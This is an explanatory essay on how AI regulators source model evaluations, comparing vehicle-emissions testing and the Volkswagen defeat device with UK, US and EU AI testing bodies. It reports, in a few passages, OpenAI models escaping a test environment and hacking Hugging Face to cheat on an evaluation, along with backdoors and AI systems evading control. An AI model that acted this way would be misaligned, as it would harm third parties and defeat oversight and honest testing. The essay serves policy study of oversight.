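# Must an AI regulator do its own technical testing, or can it rely on a network?

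## What a frontier AI regulator must test, and who can do it

Frontier AI models are among the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a small number of companies, known as developers, train them. Governments have begun to oversee these models because one that can write software or explain biology may also help someone break into a computer network or make a weapon. Much of that oversight depends on evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, what it tends to do and what a determined user can make it do. A regulator must be able to trust the results when it uses them to decide whether to restrict a model or leave it on the market.

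Test results can come from the regulator's own staff or from outsiders: experts in other public agencies, hired contractors, private evaluators, or even the developer. Older regulators divide this work in very different ways. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes, most of them American. In aviation, public bodies play a large part in designing the checks, gathering the evidence and judging it. For radio-frequency devices, private auditors gather and judge the evidence, while the public body assesses only the auditors.

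The question is pressing for AI because regulators have gained legal powers faster than they have gained people able to use them. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to evaluate frontier models, or "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the nearest category in EU law. The evaluation unit had 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In June the Commission had given a slightly higher figure of over 40 people in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety*. Days before the powers took effect, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company, to cheat on the evaluation they were taking.

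### The three steps of a test

A regulator might audit a model to find out whether it helps a novice attack a computer network. Stein and colleagues divide this kind of audit into three steps: developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it.

Before anyone tests a model, the test's developers have to describe the attacker and the harm, and then turn that description into a question that an experiment can answer, as Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues explain in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* For the novice attacker, this means setting up systems to break into, fixing a time limit, and deciding who counts as a novice and what counts as success.

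The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, commissioned RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, to study whether AI helps people carry out cyberattacks. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people with different levels of skill attempted cybersecurity challenges, including three complete attacks, each a chain of linked tasks. Half had AI tools such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and half did not. On the easiest attack, AI raised the share of novices who finished by 18 percentage points and the share of technically trained participants who finished by 5 points. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI, and most of the differences were too small to distinguish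 from chance.

These results need interpretation. The 18-point rise may be noise, or an early sign that AI narrows the gap between novices and professionals. Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain, which the RAND team interprets as help with getting started more than help with carrying out the attack. Refusals make the results harder to interpret, because half of the participants with AI had a model decline a request, and 40 per cent of those people needed three or more follow-ups. Whoever evaluates the results has to decide whether to count the refusals as a safeguard that real attackers would also meet, or as an obstacle that hid what the models could do. They also have to decide how much help to an attacker is too much, which no trial can determine.

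A different organisation can be responsible for each step. In this case AISI commissioned the work, RAND's staff ran the trial and interpreted the results, and the developers supplied the models, including their refusal behaviour. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes another division of labour, in a 2025 exercise in which government AI institutes from several countries tested AI agents together. Kenyan researchers wrote tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the main testing and analysis, and no published record shows Kenya running a model. By contrast, the same paper reports that the EU's AI Office ran tests that others had designed.

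Adan and colleagues also examined twelve African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who designed a test without controlling the computing power, data, funding and model access it depended on had at most partial independence.

Another drawback of splitting the steps is that whoever develops the test may need as much access to the model as whoever runs it, because getting the best performance out of a model often means adjusting prompts and tools to it over many attempts. Thurnherr and colleagues add that interpreting the results accurately can require detailed knowledge of how the test was developed. A regulator that only judges the results would need a full record of how the test was developed and run.

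### Levels of access

With black-box access, a tester can send inputs to a model and study its outputs, sometimes including its written reasoning. With white-box access, the tester can examine the numerical values the model computes internally and the signals that guide its training, and can retrain the model as they choose. Grey-box access lies between the two and might include the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, or permission to train the model further on the tester's own examples.

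Black-box access can go beyond what a paying customer gets. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) includes in it the use of a "helpful-only" version of a model, which has not had the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, so a tester can better tell whether a model is unable to do something or is refusing to.

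Even so, testers can try only a tiny part of the possible inputs, and the result depends on which techniques they use. Black-box methods have also proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off. Charnock and colleagues cite work in which white-box methods exposed dangerous abilities that questioning alone had missed. But a tester with deep access could leak a developer's secrets or reconstruct parts of the model. Developers can reduce that risk by keeping the model on their own servers and letting testers work through a controlled interface or on site.

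Testers need access to more than the model itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the term "outside-the-box" for access to source code, training data and the developer's internal test results, which help an outsider check the developer's claims. In January 2026 such access was still rare, and outsiders generally saw only what the developer chose to show them.

Time also limits what outside testers can do. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, at least 20 business days is considered appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. In a week, a tester can usually run existing tests and catch obvious problems, but has little time to build new tests or repeat failed ones.

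### Why a weak attempt gives false reassurance

A model that breaks into a test network has shown it can do so, but a failure shows only that one attempt didn't work. Evaluators try to draw out a model's full abilities through better prompts, tools, extra training or more computing time, which they call elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a statement about a model's abilities that doesn't describe the elicitation is a statement about one test configuration. It cites work by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, in which differences in elicitation mattered much more on certain tasks than differences between versions of a model.

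The clearest measurements are of computing time. An AI agent works in short pieces of text called tokens, and testers normally limit how many it may use. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, models solved about 8 per cent of the tasks in the institute's narrow cyber tests only when the limit was at least 10 million tokens. On a simulated network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million.

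The institute's researchers found a regular relation behind these results:

tokens needed ≈ c × (time a skilled human needs)^a

Here c is a constant and the exponent a lies between roughly 0.7 and 1.0. An agent therefore needs about five to ten times as many tokens for a task that takes a person ten times as long, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI also estimated the length of task, in human working time, that the best models complete 80 per cent of the time. The estimate rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to about 14 hours with 50 million.

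Extra computing does not improve results on every task. On a set of health questions, every model's score levelled off within the usual limit, and AISI suspects that the gains are largest where an agent can check its own work, as it can in programming or hacking. A low score is only a lower bound while performance is still rising with the budget, and becomes more informative once performance levels off. Finding out whether it has levelled off costs money, and AISI concedes that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

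A sound result can also go out of date. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the challenges from the RAND trial to Claude Code, an Anthropic program that lets a model run commands on a computer by itself. Using models available in April 2026, it solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, from prompts that contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking. The retest cannot separate the effect of newer models from the effect of letting them act directly instead of advising a person. It also involved no novices, and the target systems had no active defenders. Still, when RAND published the original trial on 28 May 2026, models already on public sale could do what its participants could not.

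### The sourcing arrangements

A regulator that needs a test done has five broad choices:

- In-house testing, in which government staff design and run the tests. AISI's work on token limits is an example.
- A public network, in which a central regulator draws on the staff and laboratories of other public bodies. The European Medicines Agency works this way with national medicines authorities.
- A hired contractor, whom the regulator chooses and pays, as AISI did with RAND.
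- Delegated testing, in which the law lets a private body, or sometimes the regulated company's own staff, carry out tests in the regulator's place. Under EU rules for medical devices, private organisations called notified bodies check many products, and the manufacturer pays them.
- Testing by the developer, which evaluates its own model and hands over the results.

These arrangements are easy to combine. A regulator might hire a contractor to design a test, have the AI developer run it, and judge the results itself.

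Testers can be compared on four properties. Independence is freedom from interests that could bias the result, and it depends heavily on who chooses and pays the tester. Competence is skill in the particular kind of test. Access covers the model and the information around it. Capacity is people, money and computing power, and above all how quickly a tester can add more of them. Stein and colleagues draw on research about auditing to sketch what to expect from four types of tester.

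| Type of tester | Independence | Competence | Access | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public body | Works under public scrutiny | Grows where the public cares about the risk | Security clearances and legal mandates | Inflexible |
| Private auditor appointed by a public body | Gains by good work, which helps win the next appointment | Specialist | Depends on security clearance | Tendering makes it inflexible |
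| Private auditor chosen by the company | Gains by leniency, which helps win the next contract | Specialist | Depends on security clearance | Flexible |
| The company's own staff | Serve the company's interests | Know the product | Internal | Directly available |

Stein and colleagues present these as ideal types and did not measure how well each kind of auditor performs. They note that many publicly appointed auditors have conflicts of interest because they also sell consulting. Their scheme has no separate category for a public network. Such a network would have the accountability of a public body and might find staff faster by borrowing them from other agencies, if those agencies employ people with the right skills. The broad pattern is still awkward for a regulator, because the testers whose capacity is easiest to expand tend to be the ones closest to the company.

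That closeness is one source of capture, in which a tester's or regulator's judgement shifts towards the interests of those it depends on. This can happen without a bribe or an order. Thurnherr and colleagues observe that an evaluator who relies on developers for repeat business has a reason to produce favourable findings. Adan and colleagues, citing earlier research, describe a similar pressure on researchers who depend on the industry's computing infrastructure and may avoid findings that could threaten their future access. Politicians can put the same pressure on a public body. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at CAISSI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

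### Regulators and testing institutes

A regulator such as the EU's AI Office has legal powers to demand information, impose fines or restrict a product, while a testing institute such as AISI has expertise but often no powers. For some time, AISI had far more staff than the AI Office. About half a year before the EU's rules for the most advanced models began to apply in August 2025, the German MEP Axel Voss counted around 85 people in the AI Office, about 30 of them assigned to implementing the AI Act. He called the office badly understaffed and contrasted it with AISI, which he said had more than 150 people in a country without an AI law. AISI began with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

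The United States has a testing centre with few powers. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House settled on a framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models in August 2026, and that participation is voluntary. An institute in that position depends on developers' goodwill for access before release. If it finds something alarming, it can warn the developer, the government or the public, but it cannot order a change. By contrast, a regulator short of testers can demand a model but still needs someone who knows how to test it.

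## A regulator with its own laboratory: vehicle emissions

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates car pollution. It decides which models manufacturers may sell, and it can check their test results at its own National Vehicle and Fuel Emissions Laboratory in Ann Arbor, Michigan. California has a similar regulator, the California Air Resources Board (CARB), with its own laboratory. Both agencies still leave most of the testing to the manufacturers.

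### How the Ann Arbor laboratory works

A manufacturer needs an EPA certificate for every new model it sells. To get one, it tests prototypes on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car drive in place. Each prototype follows a fixed sequence of speeds called a driving cycle. The manufacturer sends the results to the EPA, whose engineers review them and may repeat the test at Ann Arbor.

According to TransportPolicy's undated guide *US: Compliance and Enforcement*, the EPA repeats tests for about 15 per cent of test groups, which are sets of models with similar emissions. The agency chooses two-thirds of these groups at random. It picks most of the others because they use new technology or a new design, and some because their results came close to the legal limit. Manufacturers may watch the tests, and each car has two attempts to pass.

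A clean prototype does not guarantee that mass-produced cars will stay clean for years. *A Historical Review of the U.S. Vehicle Emission Compliance Program* (He and Jin, 2017) reports that the EPA recalled more than 30 per cent of the cars made in the programme's first 10 to 15 years, often because parts had failed or worn out. The laboratory therefore also tests used cars. The EPA says it borrows about 150 a year from private owners, who receive a loan car and a small payment. It tests up to five cars of one type and stops if the first three pass. If too many fail and the manufacturer refuses to fix the problem, the EPA tests at least ten more, checking maintenance records closely enough for the results to stand up in court. Manufacturers also run about 2,000 tests a year on used cars at their own expense, and the EPA uses the results to decide what to investigate.

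He and Jin wrote their history for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, with some funding from the EPA, so their praise for the agency warrants some caution. But in two of the cases they describe, public engineers exposed a problem that the official test had missed.

In the late 1990s an EPA engineer, Leo Breton, built a device that measured a vehicle's exhaust on the road. His colleagues fitted it to a couple of trucks to collect data for a new rule, drove them around Virginia and saw that the pollution controls were not working as expected. A tip from an engine manufacturer about its competitors suggested the same problem. The EPA then called in engines, ran them on the official test cycle and on slightly altered versions, and got very different results. Companies with about 95 per cent of the US diesel engine market had installed defeat devices,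 software that turned the controls down in normal highway driving but left them on during the test. In 1998 the companies agreed to pay $83.4 million in civil penalties.

CARB's engineers did something similar in California when they thought that Toyota's system for detecting fuel vapour leaks looked too simple, although it had worked in the official test. In 1997 they found colleagues who owned Toyotas, punched a 0.04-inch hole in each car's vapour system and drove the cars around. The detectors missed the leaks. CARB nevertheless lost its case for a recall, after Toyota argued that the rules required the detector to work only under the conditions of the official test. The federal government, which had brought its own case before that decision, won a settlement in 2003, and CARB rewrote its rule. Engineers need time to learn to suspect such problems, and a former CARB officer estimated that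 new staff took four to five years to master these diagnostic systems.

The laboratory's staff and money depend on federal politics. In 2017 the White House proposed to cut nearly all of its budget, according to Michigan Public's *Ann Arbor EPA lab maintains level playing field in auto industry* (2017). In WEMU's *Federal Cuts To The EPA Would Cut Staff In Half* (2017), a union official said that about 215 employees and contractors, half of the Ann Arbor staff, could lose their jobs. That would put the total staff at roughly 430.

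The EPA faced new cuts in 2025. Its total staff fell from 16,155 to 12,448 between January and July, as NPR's Rob Stein (2025) reported, and it closed its research office. The vehicle laboratory, which is part of the separate Office of Air and Radiation, stayed open but lost staff. In December its union blamed federal cuts for departures that had reduced the laboratory's capacity to monitor air quality, according to WEMU's *AFGE union workers at Ann Arbor's EPA lab face continuing challenges* (2025). The laboratory was still operating on 21 April 2026, when the agency's deputy administrator toured it and met staff, according to the EPA (2026).

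### European approval before 2018

In the European Union, national authorities approved each new model but relied on testing organisations they had accredited, called technical services, to run the tests. Once one country had approved a model, the manufacturer could sell it in every member state. A lenient authority in one country could therefore allow a polluting car onto roads across the Union.

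A European Parliament inquiry published in 2017 found that manufacturers could choose their technical service, and that both the services and the authorities earned a significant part of their revenue from fees (European Court of Auditors, *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal*, 2019). Most tests took place in the manufacturers' own laboratories, where a company could practise as often as it liked before inviting the technical service to the final run. The authorities and technical services carried out only the minimum checks the law required.

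US manufacturers test their own cars without an outside witness, so in that respect the American system was less independent than Europe's. The main difference, however, was that the EPA then repeated some of the tests in its own laboratory and also tested cars already in use. In Europe, manufacturers were responsible for checking cars in use, and national authorities did little further testing.

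Europe had a public laboratory that could measure the problem. In 2011 the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, reported that cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road than in laboratory tests. These gases harm health and contribute to smog. The Commission set up a working group, which decided in October 2012 to develop a road test. But the Commission could not yet withdraw a model's approval or fine its manufacturer.

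### The Volkswagen case

The ICCT looked for evidence in the United States, where limits on nitrogen oxides were much stricter. According to Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the West Virginia University engineers who took on the work, the ICCT wanted to show European legislators that diesel cars could be clean. The university's award was about $69,387 (Carder, Besch et al., 2016).

The engineers tested three diesel cars between March and May 2013. They attached portable measuring equipment to the exhausts and drove five routes in California, covering highways, city streets and mountain roads. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reported that one car emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the five routes,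 and a second emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third stayed at or below the limit except on the mountain route, where it emitted about ten times the limit.

The same two high-emitting cars passed the official cycle at CARB's laboratory in El Monte, emitting 0.022 and 0.016 grams per kilometre against a limit of roughly 0.04. Cold engines usually pollute more, but the road tests began with warm engines, so a cold start could not explain the higher emissions on the road. Thompson and colleagues did not name the manufacturers, and they confined their conclusions to the three cars they tested. According to He and Jin, the two were a 2012 Volkswagen Jetta and a 2013 Volkswagen Passat, and the third was a BMW X5.

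The university delivered its report in May 2014, having found an anomaly but not explained it. CARB and the EPA began their own investigation. In December Volkswagen started a voluntary recall of about 500,000 US cars, saying a software update would fix a technical fault.

In May 2015 CARB tested the fix by running a recalled car on the official cycles and on the road. Emissions had fallen somewhat but were still too high, and the car now failed some of the official cycles. CARB's engineers then repeated one phase of the standard test many times. At startup, the updated car injected more of the fluid that helps remove nitrogen oxides, but emissions kept rising through the test even though the catalyst was hot enough to work. In July CARB gave the results to Volkswagen and the EPA. None of the technical faults the company had suggested could explain them.

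The two agencies then told Volkswagen that they would not certify its 2016 diesel models until it explained the results. On 3 September 2015 the company admitted that it had installed a defeat device, software that detected when a car was undergoing the federal test and switched on the full pollution controls only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. About 11 million cars worldwide had the device, including almost 600,000 in the United States. In 2016 a US court approved settlements worth $14.7 billion.

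Volkswagen had sold such cars since the 2009 model year, so the public laboratories had missed the device for about five years. He and Jin attribute this partly to priorities, since diesels made up less than 1 per cent of the US car market and neither agency had chosen them for its compliance tests. But running more of the official tests would probably not have helped, because the software was built to pass them, as the El Monte results show. The EPA already used road tests on trucks, with equipment descended from Breton's, but it tested used cars with the same procedure as new ones.

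Outsiders noticed the problem because they asked a different question and drove on different roads. They still needed CARB's laboratory to show that the cars could pass the official test, and they could not make Volkswagen explain the difference. The regulators could, because CARB could change the test each time the company offered a new explanation, and both agencies could keep its next models off the market. Volkswagen confessed only after it had faced both pressures, so it is hard to say which mattered more.

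The agencies soon changed their methods. On 25 September 2015 the EPA (2015) warned manufacturers that it might test any car on driving cycles other than the official ones. By November, further tests had found evidence of defeat devices in Volkswagen's 3.0-litre diesels, including Audi and Porsche models (CARB, *Air Resources Board notifies Volkswagen about additional diesel engine violations*). Company officials then told the regulators that the problem extended to every 3.0-litre diesel from the 2009 to 2016 model years, according to a later CARB statement.

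Backdoors in AI models are similarly hard to test for. An AI regulator that only repeated a developer's tests could miss one for the same reason that El Monte did. But exhaust is easier to judge than how much a model helps an attacker, because the law sets a limit in grams.

### What Europe changed

After the scandal, authorities in eight European countries retested diesel cars. Almost all the recent models exceeded nitrogen oxide limits on the road, some by more than ten times. This does not prove that manufacturers cheated in every case, because they could also easily optimise cars for the old laboratory test. But the ICCT compared European test results with thresholds it had designed to detect defeat devices, and found suspicious emission levels in 77 to 100 per cent of tests and vehicle averages.

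*Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), which applied in full from September 2020, kept national approval but added public tests of cars already on the market. Each member state must check at least one vehicle for every 40,000 registered there in the previous year, and no fewer than five. At least a fifth of the checks must cover emissions. The minimum is small. The European Court of Auditors calculated that the Netherlands, with about 455,000 registrations in 2016, would have to test the emissions of only three cars. A member state can also pay the Commission to carry out some of its tests.

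The regulation requires the Commission to run its own tests at its own expense. The Joint Research Centre expanded its laboratories, hired and trained staff, and planned to test the emissions of 40 to 50 models a year, compared with the EPA's average of 40 between 2009 and 2013. The centre also tests vehicle safety for the Commission. Its *Vehicle Safety Market Surveillance Yearly Report* covers that work from February 2019 to the end of 2021.

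The Commission can now suspend or withdraw a model's approval, order a recall and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle, though it cannot fine a company that a member state has already fined. It also reviews the work of the national authorities. Technical services still carry out approval tests, but they are under closer supervision and must make unannounced factory inspections, according to a European Parliament summary. Independent groups with a legitimate interest in safety or the environment can test cars too, although the portable equipment alone costs around €80,000.

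The new road test had better early results than enforcement did. By November 2018, 463 types of diesel car on sale in Germany had met a road limit of 168 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. Diesels approved under the two previous standards had averaged about 800 and 450 milligrams. The European Court of Auditors warned that manufacturers might now design cars for the road test's conditions, which exclude aggressive driving and temperatures below minus 7°C.

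Enforcement depended on national authorities with a poor record. By early 2019 no member state had penalised a manufacturer for breaking the approval rules, although some had imposed fines under consumer law. Of the countries that had once tested cars on the market, only Sweden still did. The European Court of Auditors reviewed the reforms before most had taken effect, so it did not judge whether they worked.

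A later audit of carbon dioxide rules by the European Court of Auditors (2024) found that some approval authorities were still neglecting their duties. In two of the three member states visited, the authorities had not carried out the required checks on manufacturers, so the EU had too little assurance that the carbon dioxide figures manufacturers declared for new cars were accurate.

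## Government AI testing institutes in the United Kingdom and the United States

The UK's AI Security Institute is the closest AI equivalent of the EPA's vehicle-testing laboratory at Ann Arbor. It has its own engineers, computing power and test networks, so it can test developers' claims itself. But it is a research organisation with no power over sales, so it could not block the sale of an AI model as the EPA blocked sales of Volkswagen's 2016 diesels. The United States has a much smaller centre in the Commerce Department. The centre lost two directors in 2026 and has stopped publishing its results.

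### How the British institute works

The British government set up the AI Security Institute in 2023 inside its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The institute reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, in addition to policy and operations teams. It has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities and can give over £15 million to outside researchers.

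The Treasury pays for the institute's work, so the institute does not need repeat business from the companies whose models it tests, but it does recruit from them. Its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team. People with that background know how developers train and test models, but they may share some of the developers' assumptions.

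Besides hacking, staff at the UK institute study how well safeguards prevent misuse, whether models could evade human control, and how AI might influence people's views. They wrote Inspect, a program for running evaluations, and released it for anyone to use, which makes it easier for outside groups to repeat a test.

### Access by consent

DSIT said in its annual report for 2025–26 that the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 advanced models and had access agreements with the major developers. The institute can download and test open-weight models without an agreement, because their developers publish the files needed to run them. The drawback is that these models trail the best closed ones, by 6 to 10 months in the institute's 2025 evaluations. The institute later measured a smaller gap, but warned that this did not predict how soon open-weight models would match the newest closed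 ones.

The UK AI Security Institute needs a developer's consent to test a closed model before release, and no law lets it require testing. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from the institute until US officials had reviewed them. The article quotes a reason: "Because they're American companies". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic had declined for the second time within a month to submit a model.

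The White House soon withdrew the request, the Telegraph reported on 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest models after work with developers and the US government. He also told developers not to release a system whose risks they could not adequately control, and promised to legislate "wherever necessary".

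The request's withdrawal was reported little more than two weeks after the request itself, so the practical harm may have been small. But the institute could have lost access to the most important models it tested, even though it kept its staff, money and computers throughout. A regulator with a legal right to test models sold in its country would have been in a stronger position, although a foreign developer could respond by not selling there.

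### The Zero Energy test

The AI Security Institute's best-known tests use cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. An earlier range, The Last Ones, simulated a small, weakly defended company, and a complete attack took 32 steps. The institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack in April 2026, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

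The earlier ranges included a deliberately vulnerable path for the models to find. For its next test, the institute wanted a network like a well-run company's, with no deliberate way in. It spent five months designing, building and securing this range, called Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises British organisations on computer security, reviewed the design.

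The AI Security Institute published the results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Both newer OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every completed run. The times and costs below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost of using the model |
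|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure problem, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

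A model with a perfect score in 12 runs could still fail about one time in five. If its true chance of success on this network were *p* and the runs were independent, the chance of 12 successes in a row would be *p*¹², which falls below 5 per cent only when *p* is less than about 0.78. Even a success rate of about four in five would be alarming for a hardened network.

The test conditions matter more than the number of runs. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, so the institute measured what the model could do, not what a member of the public could get it to do. The network had no security team watching for intruders. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave the model more access than the testers had intended. The success rate alone cannot show how much that access helped, so someone would have to correct the error and rerun the test to find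 out.

Despite these reservations, the change since April was large. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that his staff had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". The models also formed and tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

Twelve runs at the median price cost about $2,000 in model usage, far less than the five months of specialist work on the range. Because the range was ready, the institute could test GPT-6.2 Astra in four days, from 10 to 13 November, shortly before its release. But the first models strong enough to solve Zero Energy solved it every time, so unless the institute makes the range harder, it can now separate the best models only by how quickly and cheaply they finish. A public laboratory that wants to keep testing frontier models therefore has to keep paying people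 to build new tests.

### OpenAI's own risk rating

OpenAI grades its models under its Preparedness Framework, whose highest level for hacking is "Critical". A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) in many well-protected real-world critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

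In an early assessment, OpenAI said only that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" cyber threshold. By 2 September, it had said that the model had reached it (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI's Astra Crosses 'Critical' Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days*). OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating when it released the model in November. In December, the British institute concluded that its results supported the rating for both models.

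Zero Energy is mainly relevant to the second route to "Critical", because it tests a complete attack on a protected network. A test on one simulated company cannot show that a model can defeat many real critical systems. This is also an easy case for public oversight, because the institute agreed with OpenAI, which had already given its model the worst grade available. A public tester is most useful when a developer rates a model as safe and the tester finds that it is not, though the developer could still release the model.

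### What an outside contractor could not have done

Private firms can do much of this technical work. SpecterOps helped to build Zero Energy, and the security company Irregular separately tested GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges in one suite, compared with 14 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the hard challenges, Astra's success rate was 39 per cent and Sol's was 17 per cent. Neither model solved any challenges in the hardest group, Elite.

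In some respects Irregular's tests are more informative than the institute's. They use real software and hardware, so they bear more directly on whether a model can find unknown flaws in real systems. They also come in graded levels. Irregular's figures show an older model with some ability and a newer one with more, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol scored nothing on Zero Energy and a later model scored full marks, which made the improvement look sudden. The Elite challenges are still unsolved, so they can be used to measure further improvement in the next model.

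The institute's advantage over a contractor was its place in government. The NCSC reviewed the range before the test and had advice ready when the results came out. On the same day it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which warned that frontier models had changed the calculation of risk for all organisations. The two bodies are also working out how the government should respond to incidents caused by AI agents. If a contractor did the testing, ministers would still need people who understood its report well enough to act on it.

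Government officials could also negotiate with the US government when the institute's access was in doubt. The institute can choose what to test next without waiting for a client to commission it. It plans to test other developers' models, and could compare results across companies if it keeps the test conditions the same.

A government contractor might get some of these advantages through its contract, including security clearance and a right to publish. The government would then need its own experts to write the contract and judge the work. The case for an in-house team therefore rests more on knowing which test network to build and how to respond to the result than on being able to run a model against that network.

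A government that does its own testing also has to contain any model whose safeguards its testers switch off, a responsibility it may prefer to avoid. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were running with reduced safeguards and also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, as the company acknowledged in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Nobody had instructed them to attack Hugging Face. A public laboratory that runs similar tests needs security at least as good as the developer's, and preferably better.

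### The American centre

In November 2023, under President Joe Biden, the US Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. The companies took part voluntarily, as they do in Britain.

President Donald Trump's administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). An Associated Press investigation, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), put the center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, although most leading AI developers are American.

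The US centre's leadership has been unstable. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Since then the head of the standards agency has also served as the centre's acting director. Other staff have left too.

The White House's August framework for hacking tests is voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad result can stay out. In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their developers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. By early November his administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

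The public now learns little about the centre's work. The centre used to publish reports on how safely certain AI systems performed, but it stopped, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The Associated Press contrasted this with car safety, where the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, analyses the data and shares it with the public. A buyer or a rival engineer can examine and dispute those results, but nobody outside government can do the same with an AI evaluation that the centre does not publish.

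In the same investigation, two former officials said that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The claim rests on their word, and they spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions. Critics fear that the centre might alter or soften its findings to suit the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, argued that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts should shape policy on such powerful technology. Others told the Associated Press that closer contact with the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

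The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre or explain the reporting arrangement or the missing reports. It said in a statement that Trump had formally established a "Super Intelligence Force", using his preferred term for AI, and had commissioned a report on risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. It also promised "continued U.S. leadership on SI for the benefit of the American people".

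### Independence from politicians

The Associated Press did not describe any case in which officials changed a test result. Publication may have stopped for an innocent reason, such as the loss of staff from an already small team. But a government can weaken a testing body without changing its results, by dismissing the director, declining to publish, or directing the staff to other work. Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a model has passed its tests or officials are withholding a failure.

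Public funding therefore solves only part of the independence problem. CAISI's staff do not depend on developers for their salaries, so they have less reason than a paid auditor to please OpenAI or Anthropic. But they depend on an administration that wants American AI companies to lead the world. If political leaders and companies want the same thing, pressure from the White House could bias the centre's work towards the industry as much as a commercial contract would. Companies do not all want the same thing, however, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

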